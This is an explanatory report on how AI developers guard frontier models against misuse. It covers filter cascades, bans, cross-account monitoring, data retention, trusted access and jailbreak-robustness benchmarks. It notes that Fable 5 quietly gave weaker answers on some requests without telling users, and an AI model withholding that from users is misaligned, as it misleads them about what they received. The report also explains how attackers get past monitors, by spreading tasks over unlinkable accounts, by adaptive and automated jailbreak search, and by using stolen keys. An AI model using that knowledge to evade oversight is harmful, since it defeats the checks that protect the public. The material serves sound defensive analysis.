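| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate comes from a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% in this comparison, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the new architecture.

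The gain in robustness is less certain, because finds are rare. If the first and last designs in the table were equally strong and every attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the last one about one time in seven. The bounty also doesn't represent the strongest attackers. Expert red-teamers working outside it, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without the probe.

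Other developers use related designs. OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers and later review of how people used the model, and for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read activations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier filters also had two stages, with a fast classifier that recognised only the topic and a more compute-intensive one that checked the conversations the first picked out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how Astra declines a wider range of borderline requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Google has published ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers with 2 to 27 billion parameters that predict specific types of harm.

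### What strictness costs

Claude Fable 5 shows how much usefulness a developer may give up for stricter filters. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected cybersecurity defenders, so the public version depends heavily on its safeguards. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
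|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
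| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware to defend against it | Allow |

The line between the two middle categories depends partly on what other models can do, so it moves whenever a competing model improves. It is also hard to draw from the request alone, because a request to check a program for flaws reads the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find.

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier launch, and the classifier it added after the US order blocks additional routine coding requests.

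A provider can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. At launch, Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 cannot complete the high-risk tasks. The user still gets an answer, so a false positive is much less disruptive. But a weaker model can still help a novice with easier tasks, so the arrangement also relies on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

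Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected people with biology questions much more heavily, because Fable 5 launched with almost all such questions blocked. The company reasoned that it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules, spelled out permitted uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, which was by then Claude Opus 5. The company said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it gave no rate. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists gained little.

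Users objected most strongly to a hidden restriction. Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to some requests about training advanced language models without telling the user. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A user who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may rely on it instead of rephrasing the question, complaining or using another model.

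### Rare attacks among millions of requests

Even an accurate filter is usually wrong when it blocks something, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that a model receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.05% of the rest. Those two rates are close to Anthropic's published results, but the number of harmful requests is invented. The filter stops 95 harmful requests and misses five. It also blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so the share of blocks that are correct is

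$$\frac{95}{95+50{,}000}\approx 0.19\%$$

or roughly 1 in 500. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, it would be 1 in 4,000. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in a million.

The filter can still be worth using, because stopping one serious attack may justify 500 false positives if each means only a slightly weaker answer. But raising the catch rate further can add many more false positives per attack stopped. If going from 95% to 99% doubled the false positives, the filter would stop four more harmful requests and block 50,000 more harmless ones, or 12,500 for each additional catch.

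These numbers matter most for deciding what should happen after a block. If a law required developers to ban or report every blocked user, then on these numbers about 500 innocent requests would lead to a ban or report for each harmful one. Human review would reduce the errors, but at five minutes a case, one person would need about two years of full-time work to review 50,000 cases. The total number of blocks is also a very poor measure of how many attacks a developer has stopped.

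False positives also affect some users more than others. A chemistry teacher or a security engineer may trigger the filter every week, while most people never do. Developers therefore need to measure false positive rates for the affected professions as well as for all traffic.

### When layers fail together

Suppose two filters can each block a request on their own, and that the first misses a share a of attacks and the second a share b. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past both with probability ab. If the failures have correlation ρ, the probability is

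$$ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400, get past both. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises this to about 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get through and the second filter adds no protection.

Anthropic's results suggest that real layers lie somewhere in between. In the sample of red-team prompts where refusal training left a 14% success rate, an input filter cut it to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%. The output filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input filter had let through. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and a separate classifier. Combining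 the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. A filter that uses different information can add more protection than a second filter of the same kind, even if it is simpler.

These measurements come from fixed collections of attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that defeat every layer at once. The first Constitutional Classifiers were vulnerable to such prompts. Their two filters checked different texts, but neither evaluated the answer together with the question, so one kind of disguise could get past both. Layers can also fail together if the written rules omit a dangerous technique, because every classifier trained from those rules may miss it. Since layers can fail on the same prompts, nobody can calculate how well Astra and its filters perform together from the model's 91.5% refusal rate and the filters' own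 success rate.

Protection also depends on how the filters are combined. In a cascade, the second classifier checks only what the first one flags, so an attack that the first one misses gets through. If the first stage misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses almost 6%. Cascades save money, but they protect well only if the first stage flags even doubtful requests. Filters that can each block a request on their own give better protection, but their false positives add up. Three filters that each wrongly block 0.05% of requests could together block 0.15%, which in the earlier example would be 150,000 harmless requests.

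Layers of defense are most likely to fail independently when they use different evidence. A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect that an account has submitted forty versions of the same question, but a system that keeps the account's history can.

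## Account monitoring, identity checks and restricted access

An account's history can show signs of misuse. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for requests that nearly duplicate refused ones, and for sessions that shift abruptly from harmless questions to running code or accessing sensitive data.

### From the log to the ban

An investigation may begin with an automated flag or, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* mentions, with a tip from an intelligence partner. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts involved and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards. This analysis can take hours and use an expensive model because no user is waiting for it.

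Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an investigation that began in mid-September 2025, when the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group responsible was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and at the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

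Monitoring ended this campaign, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It does not protect the first victims, but it is valuable because it limits how long an attacker can use a jailbreak and how many victims the attacker can reach.

A ban can also help other companies if the developer shares what it found. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified the users' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It published some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The study covered only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so they may not be typical.

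It is harder to tell how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 had existed for less than three months of that period, attackers may have found older models good enough, and a company can report only the misuse it has noticed.

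### What a ban is worth

Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability q. Let P be the chance that an account ever succeeds. The current attempt may work, or it may fail without a ban, in which case the attacker is back in the same position:

$$P = p+(1-p)(1-q)P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P=\frac{p}{p+q-pq}$$

Without bans, q is zero and P is 1, so a patient attacker always succeeds eventually. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, P falls to 9%. If the attacker has ten accounts, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.091)¹⁰, or about 61%. The table shows how this probability changes with the ban rate and the number of accounts, keeping p at 0.001.

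| Chance that a failure leads to a ban | One account | Ten accounts | A hundred accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

An attacker with an unlimited supply of accounts loses q(1 − p)/p of them on average before succeeding, which is about ten in the first row. Replacing ten banned accounts costs almost nothing if each new one needs only a new email address, but $3,000 if each needs an identity document that costs the attacker $300 (an invented price). Identity checks therefore make bans more effective without improving the filter, which is the main argument behind proposals to make them compulsory.

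The formula treats every account as new, but a developer that recognises a banned user's payment card or device can ban the next account sooner. The formula also covers only the attempts up to the first successful jailbreak, whereas someone running a long operation has to keep using the jailbreak. If each use carries a 1% risk of a ban, an account has only a 37% chance of still being open after a hundred uses. Bans should therefore hamper a campaign like the one in 2025 much more than they hamper a person who needs a single answer.

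Raising q, the chance that each failed jailbreak leads to a ban, also gets more innocent users banned, because their harmless requests can look like failed jailbreaks. A security engineer's harmless requests might trigger the filter twenty times a month. If the monitoring system cannot distinguish these from failed jailbreaks, the engineer has an 18% chance of being banned each month when q is 1%, and an 88% chance when q is 10%.

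### Misuse spread over many accounts

A user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts may never send a request that deserves a ban. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting tasks this way worked better than leading jailbreaks in a setting where the attacker could also use weaker models. A monitor that tracked requests across conversations helped, but attackers could still often evade it.

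One remedy is to track what each user has obtained over time. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a system that records the relevant capabilities a user ID accumulates over many sessions and gathers the evidence into a small bundle for a detector to assess. Selecting the evidence seems to matter as much as storing it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, while one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

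A record tied to one user ID is of little use against an attacker who has fifty. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They had a weaker model supervise a stronger one that never received the whole task. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but 37 to 40% of them with the stronger model's help. An ordinary monitor caught almost all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate conversations.

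Their own monitor looks for links between accounts. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. Another program converts the request and its context into an embedding $e_t$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of similar requests:

$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{j}\,\langle e_t,c_j\rangle$$

The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. When several moderately suspicious requests have accumulated and the sum of their highest scores exceeds a set threshold, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. The model also reviews single requests that look suspicious on their own. Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes far less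 work than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted a campaign as caught if a monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught up to 87% of campaigns and the standard monitor caught 75%. Both wrongly refused something in roughly 3% of innocent conversations. With a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

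That is a real improvement, but at that rate a service with a million conversations a day would wrongly interrupt about 15,000 of them. Anthropic's deployed filters refuse a far smaller share of traffic. Real attacks are also probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows.

Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests could end up in separate clusters and that ambiguous old evidence could cause false positives, so Brown and colleagues changed the design. People working on an ordinary jailbreak tend to reuse versions of it across accounts, and the monitor also caught many of these attempts, though it wasn't designed to.

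Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Three new accounts might each ask for a different harmless piece of code. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the pieces elsewhere. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies on them must make the same decisions in both. Understanding the requests better would not help, because the records don't show who receives the answers.

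Sun and colleagues calculated how well an ideal monitor could perform if it knew exactly what each request provided. The result depends on how easily the monitor can distinguish attackers from innocent users who want the same pieces. If the innocent users are recognisable regulars and the attackers are strangers, the monitor can stop every attacker who makes only one attempt by blocking 0.8% of the innocent requests for those pieces. If the innocent users also look like strangers, it must block 17.5%. Even in the first case, 37% of attacks succeed when attackers can make two attempts under different identities, and 92% succeed when they can make sixteen.

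They also tested practical monitors on 91 tasks, mixed with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of functionality. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of the innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best monitor within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed, and a version of Brown and colleagues' design stopped no attacks.

The two papers conflict less than these figures suggest. Brown and colleagues' innocent traffic was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately included many innocent people who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Brown and colleagues also counted one refusal as a catch, even if the attacker could have continued from another account. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data do not show how often innocent and harmful requests overlap. Monitoring across accounts probably works well against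 attackers who repeat themselves, and poorly against careful ones with a free supply of unlinkable identities. Sun and colleagues' remedies include reliable links between accounts, payment, rate limits and privacy-protecting credentials, most of which make a new identity harder or more expensive to obtain.

### Thirty days of customers' data

All these monitors need stored conversations, but many businesses had contracts that prohibited storage. Under zero data retention, a provider keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It would keep all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the data would help the company find new jailbreaks, detect attacks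 spread over many requests and correct false positives. Little changed for consumer app users, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

The obvious objection is surveillance, since another company would hold a law firm's privileged documents or a bank's client records for a month. In that time a hacker could steal them or a court could order their disclosure. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the company's protections. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have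 flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, and it promises not to train models on them. These measures reduce the risk of casual snooping, but they don't help customers whose obligations forbid them to share the data at all.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic conceded in June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

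In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays either in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions and send OpenAI the type and severity of any alert, but not the text. Customers who appeal can choose to share the relevant conversations.

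About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the data can stay in the customer's own cloud account while automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go directly to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default in November 2026, including for the new Fable 5.2, although some coverage had treated the announcement as the end of the retention rule. During the phased rollout, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for internal applications.

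Leaving the data with the customer meets the privacy objection fairly well but makes some misuse harder to detect. A bank's security team can act on an alert about a stolen password, but alerts don't help if the people who receive them are the ones misusing the model, though this is unlikely at large regulated companies. If an attacker used several companies' accounts, the evidence would also be split across those companies' storage, which would probably make it harder to connect. The temporary exemption leaves a bigger gap, because someone who steals an exempt company's credentials can also use the model without the data being retained. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check that traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone abuses it.

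Even full retention can miss an attacker who spreads a task over three months, because no more than about a third of the task is on file at once unless an early request triggers a flag. A longer retention period would help against such attackers, but it would also strengthen every privacy objection.

### Access for verified users

Besides using monitoring to decide whom to exclude, a developer can limit some uses to approved users through trusted access. This suits work such as penetration testing, which Anthropic distinguishes from an attack by who does it and with what authorisation.

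Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It went first to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers that had been using an earlier Mythos model since April. Anthropic adds partners in consultation with the US government, and at launch it planned a programme to which other security organisations could apply. It also planned to give a small number of researchers from life-science organisations a version that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. Each group would get only the capabilities its work requires, so a biologist who misused the model would get no help with hacking. In November 2026 the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to approved partners.

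OpenAI admits many more people through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that began in February 2026 with automated identity verification. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explains that individuals can verify themselves and companies can apply for a whole team. Members who provide more proof that they are defenders can request higher tiers. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the company began expanding the programme in April from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. Verified users must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI says the programme aims to prevent data theft, malware and unauthorised testing.

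Both arrangements exclude some people with good reasons to want access. A freelance tester, or the only security officer at a small hospital, is unlikely to become a Glasswing partner, and Fable 5 blocks penetration testing for everyone else. Meanwhile, a criminal may be able to use a jailbreak or a less restricted model. The usual reply is that early partners maintain software many others depend on, so their repairs also protect people without access. That is reasonable for flaws in widely used software, but those repairs do little for the hospital's own badly configured network. OpenAI's tiers address exclusion more directly, though they still shut out people who lack the right documents or cannot safely reveal who they are.

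A check also establishes only what it was designed to establish. When a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied. Verifying someone's name does little to establish their intentions, so OpenAI asks for further evidence before granting its higher tiers.

Stolen credentials are a more serious problem, because the thief gains the trust the real customer has earned. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that companies' software uses to connect to a model, during several break-ins. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check when the account was opened would not have stopped them, since the account belonged to a genuine customer. Monitoring might detect a sudden change in how the customer's software behaves. Anthropic gives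 stolen credentials as one of its reasons for wanting to store traffic.

A Mythos partner's credentials would be worth much more to a thief than an ordinary customer's, so verified users need at least as much monitoring as the public. Anthropic's rules are consistent with this, since the temporary exemption from 30-day retention covers the Fable models but not Mythos.

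## Measuring how hard a safeguard is to break

Filters, bans and identity checks all make misuse take more effort. A law requiring robust safeguards would have to define how much effort is enough and how testers should measure it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Testers mostly report the share of attacks that succeed on a fixed test, the hours an expert needs to break the safeguard, or the money spent searching for an attack that works. A developer can also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is low enough.

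### Success rates on fixed tests

Testers measure an attack success rate by sending a model harmful requests combined with jailbreak techniques and calculating the share that get a harmful answer. Outsiders can run this test without the developer's help and repeat it cheaply on every new model.

Some of the newest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the red-teaming company Gray Swan. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded, as did 2.9% of those concerning biological weapons. On Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon.

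An average success rate doesn't show how much attackers differ. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each.

Grading errors can also distort the result. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts for a draft jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark measures the "resilience gap", the difference between a model's safety score on ordinary harmful prompts and its score under attack. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received lower grades. But the program that graded the answers had a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of violating and acceptable answers that it misjudged, then for a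 model that gives violating answers to 10% of ordinary prompts and 40% of jailbreak prompts, it would report about 35% and 51%. A real gap of 30 points would look like 16. MLCommons considers the error rates too high for high-stakes decisions.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore also scores answers to harmless requests on the same subjects, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids disputes about the right answer, but a regulator can learn little from it about penetration testing and other work that is lawful for some users and criminal for others.

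The main weakness of fixed tests is that they favour the defender. The attacks stay the same while the developer improves the safeguards, and a developer who knows the prompts can train a model to refuse them without fixing the underlying weakness. Keeping the prompts secret, as Gray Swan does, helps, but anyone testing a hosted model still has to send them to the developer's computers. Fixed tests also omit the way real attackers try something else after a refusal, which is how contestants beat Anthropic's first classifiers. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) similarly found that fixed disguises almost never worked on newer models, and that attacks that adapted to the model's answers caused most of the remaining failures.

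### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long a skilled red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. When it published its trends report in December 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute's 40-fold rise in expert time comes from comparing two models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes to break, because a publicly known technique still worked on it. The later one took more than seven hours, and the red-teamer had to invent a new technique. Each model was evaluated only once, so luck may have greatly affected the ratio. If search times vary as much as waiting times for a random event (an exponential distribution), the results are compatible with a true ratio between about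 1 and 1,600. The need for a new technique is better evidence of progress than the 40-fold figure.

Progress also depended heavily on the developer, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

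In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to the model's system card, a document on testing and safeguards that accompanies a release, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided. OpenAI adds that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other red-teaming campaigns, which is useful evidence but covers only attacks OpenAI had already seen.

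Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 covers robustness tests by the institute, a bug bounty, internal red-teaming and work by other outside testers. Anthropic concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is the developer's own assessment of the evidence, and readers cannot compare it with a figure such as six hours.

Expert hours are easier than a success rate to relate to real attackers, but they depend on the expert's skill as well as the safeguard's strength. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, though not to copy a published one. Automation also makes an hour of work harder to interpret, because one person can direct a program that makes thousands of attempts. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of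 more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, which a count of human hours would leave out.

### The price of a search

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness in dollars. For the July 2026 edition, the team collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity.

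To save money, the team first tried each technique on eight requests in a domain and then on 24 others, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. It tested the remaining techniques on all 72 requests. A technique counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful detail.

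| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random techniques | Among 500 expert-chosen techniques | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found below about $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of techniques that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models. Both methods did best against the same combinations of model and domain (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the red-teamer did not uncover new kinds of weakness. The red-teamer's experience mainly helped in leaving out building blocks that don't work.

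The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, however, and 63 finds may be variations on a few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find one, using a formula that in simplified notation is

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K_2-K_1)\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

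Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each technique on $K_1$ = 8 requests, and a share $\bar s$ of techniques pass. The attacker then runs a full check of those on $K_2$ = 103 requests, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. N is the number of techniques in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so N/W is how many the attacker tries on average before finding one that passes both. R, which is 1 or more, raises the cost if the working techniques are near-duplicates.

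Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one technique in ten passes the screen, one in fifty passes both tests and R is 1.5. Each technique then takes 17.5 attempts on average, or 35 cents, and the search costs about $26. Without the screen, it would cost about $155. For chemical weapons requests to Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues estimate $102 with the screen and $719 without it. Across the domains where they found universal jailbreaks, their estimates with the screen range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

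In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore wrong to claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. Even expert-guided search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, though it found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

The $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical minimum, because the test found no working technique against either model. If three in every thousand random techniques worked, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues assume that working techniques are no more common than that and calculate the cost of a search from that rate. They give the same minimum, $14,200, for every model and domain where the test found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. The figure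 therefore reflects the test's limits and doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally hard to break. It is also an average, so an attacker facing that cost would have roughly a one in ten chance of success within the first $1,500.

Grading errors probably made all the models look somewhat more resistant to jailbreaks than they were. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to register as working on 75%. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the models' ranking, which also stayed the same when they changed the formula's settings. But the dollar amounts changed a lot, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's median cost across the five domains ranging from $285 to $3,300 depending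 on how the attacker screened techniques.

The price also leaves out much of what a real attacker would pay for or lose. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it leaves out banned accounts, although every failed attempt is a prohibited request that the developer might notice. The graders also did not check whether the answers were correct. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which could make the price too high, since they consider such attacks especially effective against the best-defended models. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

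### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Under the standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or readily discoverable version of the tested jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already run the necessary defences in commercial products and have described them publicly. These defences include monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

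The standard does not require a model to resist every attack, which no developer can guarantee. A developer whose model fails cannot argue that the standard is impossible to meet, because competitors have met it. Passing proves much less than failing does, and FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A court or regulator might use the standard to specify what a duty of reasonable care requires, though "reliably" and "readily discoverable" would need exact definitions. Because the standard is tied to current practice, it cannot require more than the best developers already do, and it would weaken if they all relaxed their safeguards, unless the old requirements were kept.

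FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. Either use would need regular retesting, because the July results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and newer versions are not always safer. Under random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3.

### Arguing that the risk is low enough

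None of these numbers measures how much harm a safeguard prevents. Developers can try to estimate this with a safety case. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, red-teamers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer feeds this estimate into a model of how many people would attempt serious harm, how many would give up, and how much the AI system would help the rest. The developer keeps updating the result after release, so the estimated risk rises if an easy new jailbreak appears.

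Suppose that 100 novices a year attempt some attack, and that 1% succeed without AI but 5% would succeed with an unguarded model. The unguarded model would add four successful attacks a year. If safeguards lead 90 of the 100 to give up on the model and continue without it, the model adds only 0.4. If only 50 give up, it adds two. These numbers are invented, but a real safety case would need estimates of the same quantities. Red-teamers can measure how many hours a jailbreak takes, but they can't easily measure how many would-be attackers would give up rather than spend that long.

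OpenAI argues for GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can still stop an attacker who has completed one of them. This argument is persuasive if each step needs a new jailbreak, but much weaker if one technique works at every step, as the institute's did on all of OpenAI's cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5.

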